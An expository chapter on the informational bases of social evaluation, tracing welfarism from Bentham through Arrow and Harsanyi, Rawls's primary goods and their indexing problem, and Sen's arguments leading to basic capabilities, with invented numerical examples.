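# Non-welfarist informational bases: primary goods, resources and capabilities

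## Social evaluation and its information before 1971

Social evaluation means ranking the possible conditions of a society from better to worse. Governments do it whenever they choose between budgets or health programmes, and economists and philosophers study the rules that such rankings could follow. Every rule uses some facts about people and leaves out others. A rule's *informational basis* is the kinds of facts it may use.

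For much of the twentieth century, economists judged a society on the narrow basis of its members' utility, a number for how satisfied each person is or how fully she gets what she prefers. From about 1970, critics proposed alternatives. The philosopher John Rawls proposed primary goods, such as liberties and income; the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed resources; and the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do or be. Others have argued for opportunities, or for a money measure built from people's own preferences. The ideas these critics criticized and the tools they used both came from the welfare economics of the preceding decades.

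### Ranking social states

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1950) defined the social states that an evaluator ranks. A social state is a complete description of a society: how much of each commodity each person holds, how much each person works, what resources go into each kind of production, and how much collective activity there is, such as municipal services and putting up statues. A ranking of social states is an ordering if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two states x and y, either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x. It is transitive if x ranks no lower than a third state z whenever x ranks no lower than y and y no lower than z.

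Nobody can rank descriptions of that size one by one. A rule makes ranking possible by selecting a few features and treating states that share them alike. If a finance minister ranks budgets by national income alone, two budgets with the same national income tie, even if one leaves a tenth of the population hungry. Adding the number of hungry people to her informational basis breaks this tie but not others. She cannot solve the problem by using every fact, because no two states agree in every fact. Such a rule could never apply a judgement about one case to another, and would amount to a list of separate verdicts.

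Majority voting leaves out information about who is well off and who is not. Suppose three people hold 60, 30 and 10 slices of a cake. One proposal takes four slices from the person with 60 and gives two to each of the others. A rival proposal takes four slices from the person with 10 and gives two to each of the others. If everybody votes for a larger share, both proposals pass by two votes to one. The ballots record only who prefers what, so majority rule cannot distinguish between the proposals. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), gives this as a reason why voting rules suit elections and committees but not judgements of social welfare, since voting data offer no direct way to compare one person's well-being with another's.

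### Utility, and rules for combining it

The word "utility" has two meanings, and the difference matters in many of the later disputes. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, traced the change from one to the other. For Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians, utility was the power of things to produce satisfaction, and a person's happiness was the sum of her satisfactions. After Vilfredo Pareto's work in the early 1900s, economists came to use utility only to represent preference, with x assigned a higher number than y if the person would choose x over y. Her motives are irrelevant, provided her choices are consistent. A nurse who takes a gruelling post out of duty has higher utility in this sense, even though she may well get less satisfaction. The numbers show only how a person ranks the options, so 1, 2, 3 and 10, 200, 201 describe the same preferences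 over three options.

Some theorists intend neither sense exactly. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, treat utility as an index of how good a person's whole life is from her own point of view. They count health, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships as part of it, and accept that it can differ from her actual preferences when she is irrational, altruistic or badly informed.

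The least demanding rule for deriving a social ranking from individual preferences is the *Pareto principle*. One state is better than another if everyone prefers it. In the indifference version, two states are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. Few people object to the principle at first sight, but it settles few policy questions, since almost any tax or reform leaves somebody worse off. Arrow added that there is no reason to limit policy to changes that injure no one, unless one is willing to treat the existing distribution as sacred.

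To go further, an evaluator needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Utilitarians add up utilities and prefer the larger total. *Maximin* ranks states by how well off the worst-off person is in each. *Leximin* does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates the difference with the distributions (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). Maximin ranks all three equally because the lowest number in each is 1, while leximin ranks the first lowest and the third highest.

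The sum of utilities requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, while maximin requires levels to be comparable. Suppose two people have utilities (2, 7) in state x and (4, 4) in state y. The sum ranks x higher, by 9 to 8, and maximin ranks y higher, by 4 to 2. If gains and losses are comparable but levels are not, the starting point of each person's scale is arbitrary, so an evaluator may add 10 to all of the first person's figures. This gives (12, 7) and (14, 4). The sum still ranks x higher, by 19 to 18, but maximin now does too, because the second person has the lower figure in both states. If only levels are comparable, the evaluator may instead apply the same increasing function to everyone's original utilities, such as the logarithm to base 2. This gives about (1, 2.8) and (2, 2). Maximin still ranks y higher, but now the sum does too. Rejecting either kind of comparison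 therefore rules out some ways of combining utilities.

### Welfarism

Utilitarians and those who apply maximin to utility disagree about distribution. They agree that utilities are the only thing to look at. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defined this common ground, *welfarism*, as the view that one can judge the goodness of a state entirely by the goodness of the utilities in it. In symbols,

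W = F(u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ),

where uᵢ is the utility of person i in the state, n is the number of people, and F is whatever rule combines the figures. Utilitarianism makes F the sum. Maximin makes it the smallest of the figures. Leximin has the same informational basis, though it orders whole lists of utilities instead of giving each list a single score.

Under welfarism, two states must rank equally if each person has the same utility in both, whatever else differs between them. Suppose the police open private letters in one state but not in another, and other differences happen to offset the effect on each person's utility. A welfarist must call the states equally good. D'Aspremont states a version of this condition, called strong neutrality, that also applies across different pairs of states. If state a has the same list of utilities as state c, and b has the same list as d, then a must rank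 against b exactly as c ranks against d, even if one comparison is about wages and the other about freedom of worship.

A welfarist can care a great deal about poverty, illness or censorship, because all of these normally lower people's utility. She can also take inequality into account by choosing an F that gives extra weight to low utilities. Blackorby and colleagues say that welfarist principles treat freedom and autonomy as instrumental, valuable for what they contribute to well-being, so they think a welfarist needs a broad notion of well-being. But a welfarist cannot give a fact any weight beyond its effect on somebody's utility.

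### How it became the standard view in economics

Until the 1930s the leading welfare economists, among them Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, were utilitarians who thought of utility as satisfaction. Their argument for redistribution was that the more income a person has, the less she values one more pound, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should raise total satisfaction.

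In *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that economics cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Diminishing marginal utility holds within one person's scale of values, he argued, and nothing in economics links that scale to anybody else's. If A has £1,000 a year, B has £2,000, and each insists on getting more satisfaction at the margin, asking them cannot settle the matter, and a blood test would measure only their blood. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people," he wrote. Robbins claimed that defenders of redistribution relied on a convention or a value judgement and should stop presenting it as science, but he did not conclude that redistribution was wrong. In 1981 he explained that he had meant to clarify the status of such comparisons, which he thought useful and necessary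 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Many economists gave up interpersonal comparison altogether, which left them with the Pareto principle. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend it by asking whether those who gain from a change could compensate those who lose, even if they never do. Tibor Scitovsky soon found that this test can rank x above y and also y above x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a moral objection. If the gainers do compensate the losers, the change is already an improvement under the Pareto principle, and if they do not, the losers are still worse off.

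Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 acknowledged that ranking societies requires ethical assumptions, and they wrote these assumptions into a social welfare function. In Arrow's account, Bergson's function could take any component of the social state as an input, so its general form was not welfarist. It became welfarist when its users added the assumption that individual preferences should decide, which gives the textbook formula W(U₁(x), ..., Uₙ(x)). Some economists worked out the conditions for efficiency but then declined to make any interpersonal judgement. Samuelson compared them to someone who pours a glass of water and refuses to drink it.

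Arrow asked whether any general procedure could turn individual orderings of social states into a social ordering. He found that with at least three states and at least two people, no procedure can meet a few mild conditions. The later version of the theorem has four: the procedure must work for every possible set of individual preferences, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two states only by how people rank those two, and give no one the power of a dictator. Arrow let people order states by any standard, including a belief in equality, so facts about income could affect the social ordering, but only through people's preferences. Sen later pointed out that together the conditions force the evaluator to ignore the nature of the states and look only at the preferences for and against them.

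John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, reintroduced comparable utilities in two arguments. In 1953 he imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. An observer who follows the standard theory of choice under risk ranks societies by average utility. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and a social planner all follow that theory, and the planner respects individual preferences between risky prospects, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem is sound, but the observer argument supports utilitarianism less firmly than Harsanyi believed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the numbers that describe an observer's attitude to risk need not be the ones a utilitarian wants to add up, and a very cautious observer would rank societies in a way close to maximin.

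In Sen's reading, economists from Robbins to Arrow narrowed the information they allowed themselves to use. Bentham's followers had ignored distribution but compared people's gains and losses, and their successors stopped making even those comparisons. In 1970 Sen proposed a framework that allowed comparisons between people again. This mattered because measuring each person's utility more finely does not remove Arrow's impossibility if such comparisons are still ruled out, whereas comparing who is better off than whom is enough to escape it. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, still judged this kind of richer information to be the most promising way to avoid the impossibility.

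In most of these disputes, economists argued about how much information utility figures could provide, but hardly discussed whether anything other than utility should count. The Pareto indifference principle helped discourage debate on the second question because, together with a broad domain and an independence condition, it implies welfarism. But the mathematics of comparison does not require the figures to be utilities, so once economists had readmitted comparisons between people, they had to specify what they were comparing.

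### Four people and three measures

The people and figures in this table are invented. Higher numbers are better. The capability score represents how much a person is able to do and be, such as getting around or taking part in local life. The satisfaction score represents how content she says she is.

| Person | Circumstances | Income | Capability score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | Uses a wheelchair, cheerful | 100 | 45 | 80 |
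| Ben | No special needs or tastes | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Carl | Has costly tastes | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Dina | Poor and content | 40 | 60 | 85 |

Suppose a council has money to help one of them and has agreed to use maximin, so the money goes to whoever is worst off. That person is Dina if the council measures income (40), Ana if it measures capability (45), and Carl if it measures satisfaction (40). The recipient changes with the measure, even though the councillors' view of fairness and everyone's situation stay the same.

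The choice between income and satisfaction can reverse a person's rank. Dina has the lowest income of the four and the highest satisfaction. Suppose the council moves 10 units of income from her to Carl, raising his satisfaction from 40 to 45 and lowering hers from 85 to 70. Under maximin, this is an improvement if the measure is satisfaction, because the lowest level rises, but a loss if the measure is income, because the lowest income falls from 40 to 30.

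Social evaluation has to settle two largely separate questions, what to measure about each person and how to combine the measurements into one judgement. A government that tracks total national income adds up incomes and a classical utilitarian adds up satisfactions, but either could switch to maximin and keep the same measure. The two questions are easy to confuse. Sen remarked that people often think Rawls judged a society by the utility of its worst-off member, when Rawls applied his principle to primary goods. Blackorby and colleagues, writing from a welfarist position, separate the questions too. If someone reduces functionings (the things people actually do or are) and capabilities to a single figure of advantage for each person, she can use that figure in the same formulas that welfarists use for utility.

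The separation is not perfect, because the way figures are combined affects what information the measure must provide. The council needs only to know who is lowest to apply maximin to the table, but to maximise a total it would need to know how much a given sum of money would raise each person's score, which the table does not show.

An evaluator who has settled on which attributes count must still decide how much of one makes up for a lack of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difficulty with two people, Ann and Bob, and two attributes, which one can think of as income and health. In the first society Ann has (1, 1) and Bob has (2, 2). In the second, Ann has (1, 2) and Bob has (2, 1). If the evaluator scores each person by adding the two attributes, the scores are 2 and 4 in the first society and 3 and 3 in the second. The totals tie at 6, and maximin ranks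 the second society higher. If she thinks that good health cannot make up for a low income, or the reverse, she may score each person by the worse of the two attributes. The scores are then 1 and 2 in the first society and 1 and 1 in the second, so maximin ranks the two equally, while the total is higher in the first, at 3 against 2.

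## Rawls's primary goods and how to index them, 1971–1990

John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 as a systematic alternative to utilitarianism. He replaced the sum of utilities with a rule that favours those who have least, as measured by a list of goods. Because the list has several items, he needed a way to weigh them against one another.

### The list and the principles

Rawls's principles apply to the *basic structure* of a society, meaning the main political, economic and social institutions that assign rights and divide the proceeds of cooperation. He argued that people would choose these principles in an *original position*, an imagined meeting in which nobody knows her own talents, class or aims in life. The first principle gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can enjoy together. The second allows social and economic inequalities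 only if offices are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls called this last condition the *difference principle*.

Anyone who applies the difference principle has to know what counts as a benefit. Rawls's answer was *primary goods*, which Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, describes as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he grouped them under five headings:

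- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association, the integrity of the person, and the political liberties
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities
- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that citizens normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth

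Equal liberty has strict priority over the whole second principle, and fair opportunity has strict priority over the difference principle, so no rise in the incomes of the poor can justify unequal liberty or closed offices. In a just society everyone therefore has the same liberties and fair opportunity, and people differ only in the last three goods. The difference principle applies to an index of these three goods. The least advantaged are those with the lowest index over a complete life, and the principle amounts to maximin with index numbers in place of utilities.

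Rawls expressed the contrast with utilitarianism in two formulas. A utilitarian who compares people's well-being uses

w = u(x, y),

where x covers a person's circumstances, including her goods and rights, and y covers everything about her that affects how satisfied she is with them, such as her abilities, tastes and aims. Rawls used

g = f(x, p),

where g is the index, x is her bundle of primary goods, and p is a fixed set of characteristics that he attributed to every citizen able to cooperate with others over a complete life. Because p is the same for everyone, two people with the same bundle have the same index. If Ana, Ben and Carl in the earlier table have equal rights and positions as well as equal incomes, they tie, despite Ana's wheelchair and Carl's costly tastes.

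### Why Rawls counted goods instead of satisfaction

Rawls thought that citizens of a free society have conflicting conceptions of a good life and share no scale on which to compare them. He imagined a society in which half the people value the contemplation and gentle care of nature, the other half enjoy risk and rivalry, and each half regards the other's way of life with distaste. Comparing satisfaction across the two halves would require everyone to share a ranking of whole lives, including the aims and characters of the people who live them. In 1972, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had proposed a way to construct such a ranking. He argued that if two people's preferences differ, something about them must cause the difference. Once the evaluator treats that cause as part of what people are ranking, their preferences coincide.

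Rawls objected that people who accepted this ranking would be "bare persons", ready to abandon any conviction or loyalty if a different one promised them a higher place. Arrow, who had explored a similar construction, also worried that it denied people's individuality. Rawls's argument is strongest against a complete ranking of lives. He did not show that every comparison of well-being is impossible, since the two halves of his society could still agree that someone in constant pain is badly off. He needed only the claim that people with very different aims can agree more easily on a list of rights and means than on a measure of success in life.

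He also held that some satisfactions have no claim on society. If a majority wants to suppress a minority's religion, a utilitarian has to include the majority's satisfaction in the total, and it may outweigh the minority's loss. For Rawls, the principles of justice come first and limit the aims people may pursue, so an aim that violates them has no weight, however strongly people hold it.

His third reason was that citizens are responsible for their own ends. He described one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. With equal incomes the second person is less satisfied, but Rawls thought this gave him no claim to more. Citizens take some part in forming their tastes, and Rawls thought that accepting such a claim would treat them as "passive carriers of desires". People with cheaper tastes have presumably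 adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect, and he considered it unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. He called this a social division of responsibility, in which society secures the liberties, the opportunities and a fair share of the other goods, and individuals fit their aims to that share. He acknowledged that the argument assumes people can revise their preferences, which is less plausible for some tastes than for others.

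### Finding the worst-off with two bundles

A person who has more of every primary good than another is better off, and we don't need to weight the goods to know this. In *The Indexing Problem Part One*, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013) describes the harder case in which one arrangement offers more income but less power than another.

In an invented example, two people have equal liberties, opportunities and bases of self-respect. A warehouse worker has an income of 50 and an authority score of 20. A member of a small cooperative, who votes on how to run it, has an income of 30 and an authority score of 50. If one point of authority is worth k units of income, the index is 50 + 20k for the warehouse worker and 30 + 50k for the cooperative member. The difference principle requires institutions that improve the prospects of whoever is worse off, which is the cooperative member if k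 is below 2/3 and the warehouse worker if k is above it. The list of primary goods does not fix k. Rawls thought that choosing between a democracy based on private property and democratic socialism involves weighing authority, income and self-respect, and that income and wealth alone could not settle the choice.

Rawls tried to simplify the indexing problem. His order of priority removes liberties and opportunities from the index, so they need no weights. He also argued that an evaluator needs weights only for the least advantaged group, because people in better positions often have more of every unequally shared good, and it is enough to know that they are better off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he assumed that income and wealth correlate with power and authority closely enough for income to identify the least advantaged group.

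These assumptions would solve the problem in a society where the goods rise and fall together. They do not help with the warehouse worker and the cooperative member, because the evaluator must set the weights before she can identify who is least advantaged.

To set the weights, Rawls proposed taking the standpoint of a representative member of the least advantaged group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational for that person to prefer. He admitted that this relies on "intuitive estimates". In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey finds the proposal vague and suspects that it involves some kind of averaging. Members of the group may disagree about how much authority is worth, and common weights then impose other people's priorities on some of them. But weights that follow each person's preferences seem to lead back towards welfarism.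 The philosopher Richard Arneson set out this dilemma in 1990.

### Arrow's objection and Rawls's answer

The best-known criticism of the index came from Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. He noted that under Rawls's scheme a person satisfied with water and soy flour is as well off as someone with the same income who is desperate without rare clarets and plovers' eggs. He also gave the example of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If this person is worse off than a healthy person with the same income, Rawls must add health to the list of primary goods. He would then have to weigh health against wealth, and people differ over that as they differ in their utility functions.

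Arrow concluded that as long as there is more than one primary good, putting them on a common scale is in principle as difficult as comparing one person's utility with another's. If Rawls could reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians could do the same and add up the amounts. Arrow granted that Rawls still needs less information than a utilitarian, since maximin requires comparing only levels.

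Arrow was also sceptical about the priority of liberty, which keeps liberty out of the index. Rawls had argued that, above a certain level of wealth, people will not give up liberty for economic gains. Arrow took this to be an empirical judgement about what people want. If it is true, a utilitarian would also put liberty first, because liberty would already have priority in each person's utility.

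In his 1982 essay, Rawls set the haemophiliac's case aside by assuming that everyone's physical and psychological capacities fall within a normal range. He suggested that a legislature might decide how much to spend on ordinary health care, and thought that Sen's idea of basic capabilities might complement primary goods in dealing with special needs.

Rawls agreed with economists that the index does not belong to theory in their sense. He called it "a moral and practical problem", not an attempt to measure a psychological attribute accurately. Citizens who disagree about the good life need a public standard for their claims on one another, and it only has to fit their sense of justice closely enough to sustain willing cooperation. The parties in the original position settle the general form of the index and constraints such as the priority of liberty. Legislators and others can fill in the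 weights later, when they know more about their society.

This answers part of Arrow's objection, because the weight given to authority relative to income need not correspond to any hidden quantity such as a person's utility. A legislature can debate and adopt a weight, as it does a tax rate. But Rawls did not say what the weights should be, or how citizens should choose between rival proposals. In the same essay he declined to consider the index for the general case and applied the difference principle only to income and wealth.

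Fleurbaey judges that the reply does not meet Arrow's challenge, though he takes from it the idea that fairness should shape the index. He also quotes Rawls, who in 1993 assumed that all citizens need roughly the same kind of primary goods to carry out their plans, and wrote that without such assumptions the index problem is "known to be insoluble".

### What Plott and Blair proved

Arrow had argued informally that the index was difficult. Other theorists applied the mathematics of social choice to it, and the link becomes clear if goods take the place of voters. Each good provides a ranking of people, from those who have most of it to those who have least, and the index has to combine these rankings into one. Suppose that three people, A, B and C, rank as follows:

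| Good | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A | B | C |
| Authority | B | C | A |
| Bases of self-respect | C | A | B |

An evaluator might rank one person above another if she has more of most of the goods. This rule can place A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that nobody is worst off. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority rule. Applied to an index of goods, one of the theorem's conditions is that the index compare any two people only by their order on each good. If the index meets all the conditions and there are three or more people, one good must act as a dictator, meaning that whoever has more of it counts as better off, however little she has of the others.

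The economist Charles Plott published an impossibility result for Rawls's theory in 1978. Ten years later Douglas Blair proved that the only methods of combining several primary goods into an index that are consistent with Rawls's analysis are very simple and unattractive ones, in which some goods matter radically more than others. One such index ranks people by income and uses authority only to break ties. It would place the cooperative member below the warehouse worker however much authority she had. Rawls gave reasons for putting liberty strictly ahead of income, but none for treating income and authority this way.

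The formula 50 + 20k avoids the dictatorship of one good because it uses amounts as well as ranks and sets an exchange rate between the goods. Anyone who uses such a formula has to justify the rate. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), the philosopher Allan Gibbard instead used a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, and did not construct an index.

### Leisure and the choice of the list

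Rawls's original list did not include leisure. The economist Richard Musgrave objected in 1974 that a government can redistribute income but not free time, so a tax on income favours people who prefer leisure. Desmarais-Tremblay (2026) recounts in *Incentives and taxation in Rawls's institutional theory of justice* that Musgrave named recluses, saints and scholars who do no consulting among those who benefit, since they earn little and contribute little to redistribution.

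*Leisure* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, distinguishes two problems for the difference principle. If a skilled worker earns in 20 hours a week what an unskilled worker earns in 60, the principle seems to treat them as equals. And if two people could earn the same but one surfs all day off Malibu, the principle seems to favour the surfer. The entry argues that both worries are overstated, because the principle compares the lifetime expectations of groups rather than the actual earnings of individuals. This defence depends on how the least advantaged are defined. A surfer with good prospects is excluded if the group is defined as unskilled workers, but may be included if it is defined as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, the definition Rawls tended to prefer.

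Rawls (1974) responded to the objection in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* by suggesting that leisure be added to the index. He later explained how to do this, after a 1987 discussion with the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who wanted society to pay everyone an unconditional cash grant. The index could count 24 hours minus a normal working day as leisure. People who surf all day would then have to support themselves.

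To reach that verdict, Rawls needs another exchange rate, this time between leisure and income. With an eight-hour working day, a worker has 16 hours outside work and the surfer has 24. If the lowest-paid worker earns £10,000 a year and the surfer earns nothing, the surfer avoids being worst off only if the eight extra hours a day count for at least £10,000 in the index. Adding leisure to the index deals with Musgrave's case but makes Arrow's problem larger.

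The change also shows that usefulness was not Rawls's only test for including a good. Free time helps with almost any plan of life, so on that test leisure should have been on the list from the start. By 1982 Rawls denied that a survey of people's ends could settle what belongs on the list. He derived it from an ideal of citizens as people who can act justly, form and revise their own aims, and cooperate over a complete life. Desmarais-Tremblay connects Rawls's treatment of the surfer with a vision of society as a cooperative venture in which everyone who can work must do so. Van Parijs thought that equal freedom for people with different conceptions of the good life was a reason to pay the surfer too. The list therefore depends on a judgement about what citizens owe one another, and some citizens will reject that judgement.

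Others have proposed further additions on similar grounds. Udell (2018), in *Rawls, Libertarianism, and the Employment Problem*, would include employment, so that the parties in the original position would adopt a principle of full employment. Rawls did not add health, which he had classed in 1971 as a natural good that institutions influence but do not directly control. The haemophiliac thus has the same index as a healthy person with the same income, rights and position. Sen accused Rawls of making a fetish of goods because of cases like this.

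## Sen's arguments against judging by utility alone, 1970–1980

Rawls compared people's shares of goods because he thought utility was the wrong thing to compare. Sen agreed about utility, but came to think that a list of goods also leaves out something important. He reached this view over about ten years, starting from a problem about rights.

### The liberal paradox

Economists who refused to compare one person's utility with another's still accepted the Pareto principle. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even this principle can conflict with a very small amount of personal liberty. In his example, a prude and a lewd person have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sexual content. Either the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it, or nobody does.

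| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it |
| Lewd person | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would like it even more if the prude had to read it.

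Suppose a liberal society lets a prude and a lewd person each decide whether to read a book. The prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The lewd person prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so the lewd person reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so by the Pareto principle the prude reading it is better. Each of the three options is worse than another, so none is best.

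Sen's theorem shows that a rule produces a cycle for some preferences if it works for every possible set of preferences, respects unanimous preferences, and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it does not assume that the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The prude and the lewd person could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd person does not. A liberal may see nothing wrong with this, since people often trade away what they have a right to. But someone who ranks social states still has to judge whether the result is better than one in which each person reads what he likes.

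Rights of this kind conflict with welfarism even without the Pareto principle. Under strong neutrality, a welfarist ranking cannot depend on what the choice is about. If the prude's preference decides the ranking when the choice is about his own reading, regardless of anyone else's utility, it must also decide the ranking in every other choice, which would make him a dictator. The same reasoning would make the lewd person a dictator, and they cannot both be dictators if they disagree about anything.

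The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account of freedom, on which a person is free if nobody has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, found that this freedom, when stated formally, closely resembles Sen's minimal right and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### Equal utilities in different societies

In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) turned from the Pareto principle to welfarism as a whole. He criticised how utilitarians decide which states of affairs are best, without disputing consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one that leads to the best state of affairs.

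Suppose a poor person has a utility of 3 and a rich person has 12. If the government taxed the rich person and gave food to the poor one, the poor person's utility would rise to 8 and the rich person's would fall to 10. Suppose the utilities would also be 8 and 10 if the government instead let the poor person, who is a sadist, torture the rich one. A welfarist has to judge the two outcomes equally good, so if she thinks the tax improves on the original state, she has to think the torture does too.

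Rawls would give the sadist's pleasure no weight. In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Sen pointed out that a critic can reject welfarism while still giving that pleasure some weight. If she gives it less weight than an equally intense pleasure from food or work, she is using information about where the pleasure came from, which welfarism rules out.

Sen distinguished two ways in which facts other than utility can matter. First, they may bear on how well a person's life is going. Someone who judges well-being partly by pleasure and satisfied desires, and partly by whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed, is not a welfarist in Sen's sense. Second, they may support a claim that is not about well-being. A woman who demands the same wage as the men beside her need not argue that she is worse off than they are. She can ask why she should get less for the same work. A worker who objects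 to exploitation may be saying that he deserves what he has produced. Such claims have played a large part in social movements, and Sen found it hard to believe that they were only indirect ways of asking for more well-being.

### A disabled person's share

Most of "Equality of What?" concerns people's needs and sets these other claims aside. Its main example is a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as another person, whom Sen called a "pleasure-wizard". Suppose Paul, the disabled person, and Rosa, the pleasure-wizard, have the same rights and opportunities, and a government has 100 units of income to divide between them. Suppose also that an income of y gives Rosa a utility of √y and Paul a utility of ½√y.

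| Rule | Paul's income | Rosa's income | Paul's utility | Rosa's utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Leximin of utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference principle | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

At equal incomes, one more unit of income raises Rosa's utility twice as much as Paul's. A utilitarian therefore moves income to her until another unit would benefit them equally, which happens when she has four times as much as he does. Paul is then worse off both because he gets less utility from any given income and because he has less income. If they had the same utility function, equal incomes would maximize total utility and also give them equal utility. Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the equality depends on people being alike.

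Harsanyi defended the utilitarian division as fair, arguing that only utilitarians avoid "unfair discrimination" between equally urgent needs, because they give a unit of utility the same importance whoever receives it. Sen replied that this measures the urgency of a need only by how much utility the next unit of income would bring, and ignores how badly off the person already is. A utilitarian could rescale the figures so that Paul's gains count for more. But the figures would then reflect a moral judgement about Paul instead of how much he benefits, and almost nobody would have reason to object to adding them up.

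Sen accepted that disabled people often gain more than others from extra income, and that a utilitarian will then give them more. He claimed only that nothing guarantees this. In 1973 he had proposed an axiom that always gives more income to a person who gets less utility than others from any given level of income. By 1979 he considered this axiom stronger than necessary, because giving even some weight to a person's low utility already departs from utilitarianism.

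Leximin gives Paul the larger share, but Sen found it too extreme. It ignores how much the better-off person loses. With utilities listed for two people, it ranks (3, 2) above (10, 1) just as it ranks (3, 2) above (4, 1). It also lets the worst-off person's interest override those of a million others. Sen had proved that this problem remains even if a worse-off person gets priority only when exactly one better-off person stands to lose. If the rule must handle every possible set of utilities and compare two states only by the utilities in them, this restricted version implies full leximin, and so ignores the number of people who lose as well as the size of their losses.

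The difference principle gives Paul neither more nor less because of his disability. Rawls had defended leaving such cases aside, arguing that they can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answered that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thought the problem extended beyond hard cases. People's needs vary with their health, the climate, where they live, the work they do, and their body size, which affects how much food and clothing they need. An index of primary goods does not reflect these differences.

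Now suppose that Paul is cheerful, perhaps because he expects little or, in one of Sen's examples, because his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow. This adds about 3.5 to his utility at every income in the figures above. With 50 units each, he and Rosa both have a utility of 7.1, so leximin now divides the income equally. Giving him 20 still produces the largest total utility, because his cheerfulness does not change how much utility he gains from an extra unit of income. The difference principle still gives him 50. He now has no claim to extra help under any of the three rules, although he has as much trouble getting about as before.

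Combining the rules does not help either. Max, a third hypothetical person, can walk but has the same income, rights and level of utility as Paul. He also gains as little as Paul from more money, because shopping bores him. An evaluator who knows only their utilities and primary goods cannot distinguish them, however she weighs the figures. If she thinks Paul has a claim that Max lacks, she needs another kind of information.

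This argument depends on accepting that cheerful Paul has such a claim. A utilitarian can answer that public money should go where it does the most good, and that a contented person can wait. Sen put the point conditionally, addressing it to people who would still want to help Paul even though the help is expensive, he is happy, and he has the same goods as everyone else.

### Fetishism and basic capabilities

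Sen found an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory, by which he meant that Rawls treated goods as if they were themselves a person's advantage, when advantage is a relation between a person and goods. A bicycle, for example, is worth much more to someone who can ride it than to someone who cannot. Utilitarians recognise this relation, since they value income for what it does for people. But they look only at people's mental reactions, so they can overlook the disadvantage of someone who rarely leaves the house but is cheerful about it.

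What a person is able to do lies between the goods they have and their reaction to those goods. Sen called these abilities *basic capabilities*. His examples were the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the social life of the community. "Basic capability equality" would make people equal in such abilities. Under it, Paul has a claim whatever his mood, and Max has none. Sen only sketched the idea in the lecture and turned it into a formal model from 1985.

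Sen presented his focus on capabilities as an extension of Rawls's approach. Rawls had explained the importance of primary goods by what they enable people to do, but then counted income instead of what income does, and the social bases of self-respect instead of self-respect. This would matter little if people were very similar, but they turn goods into abilities at different rates, so equal goods can leave them with very unequal abilities.

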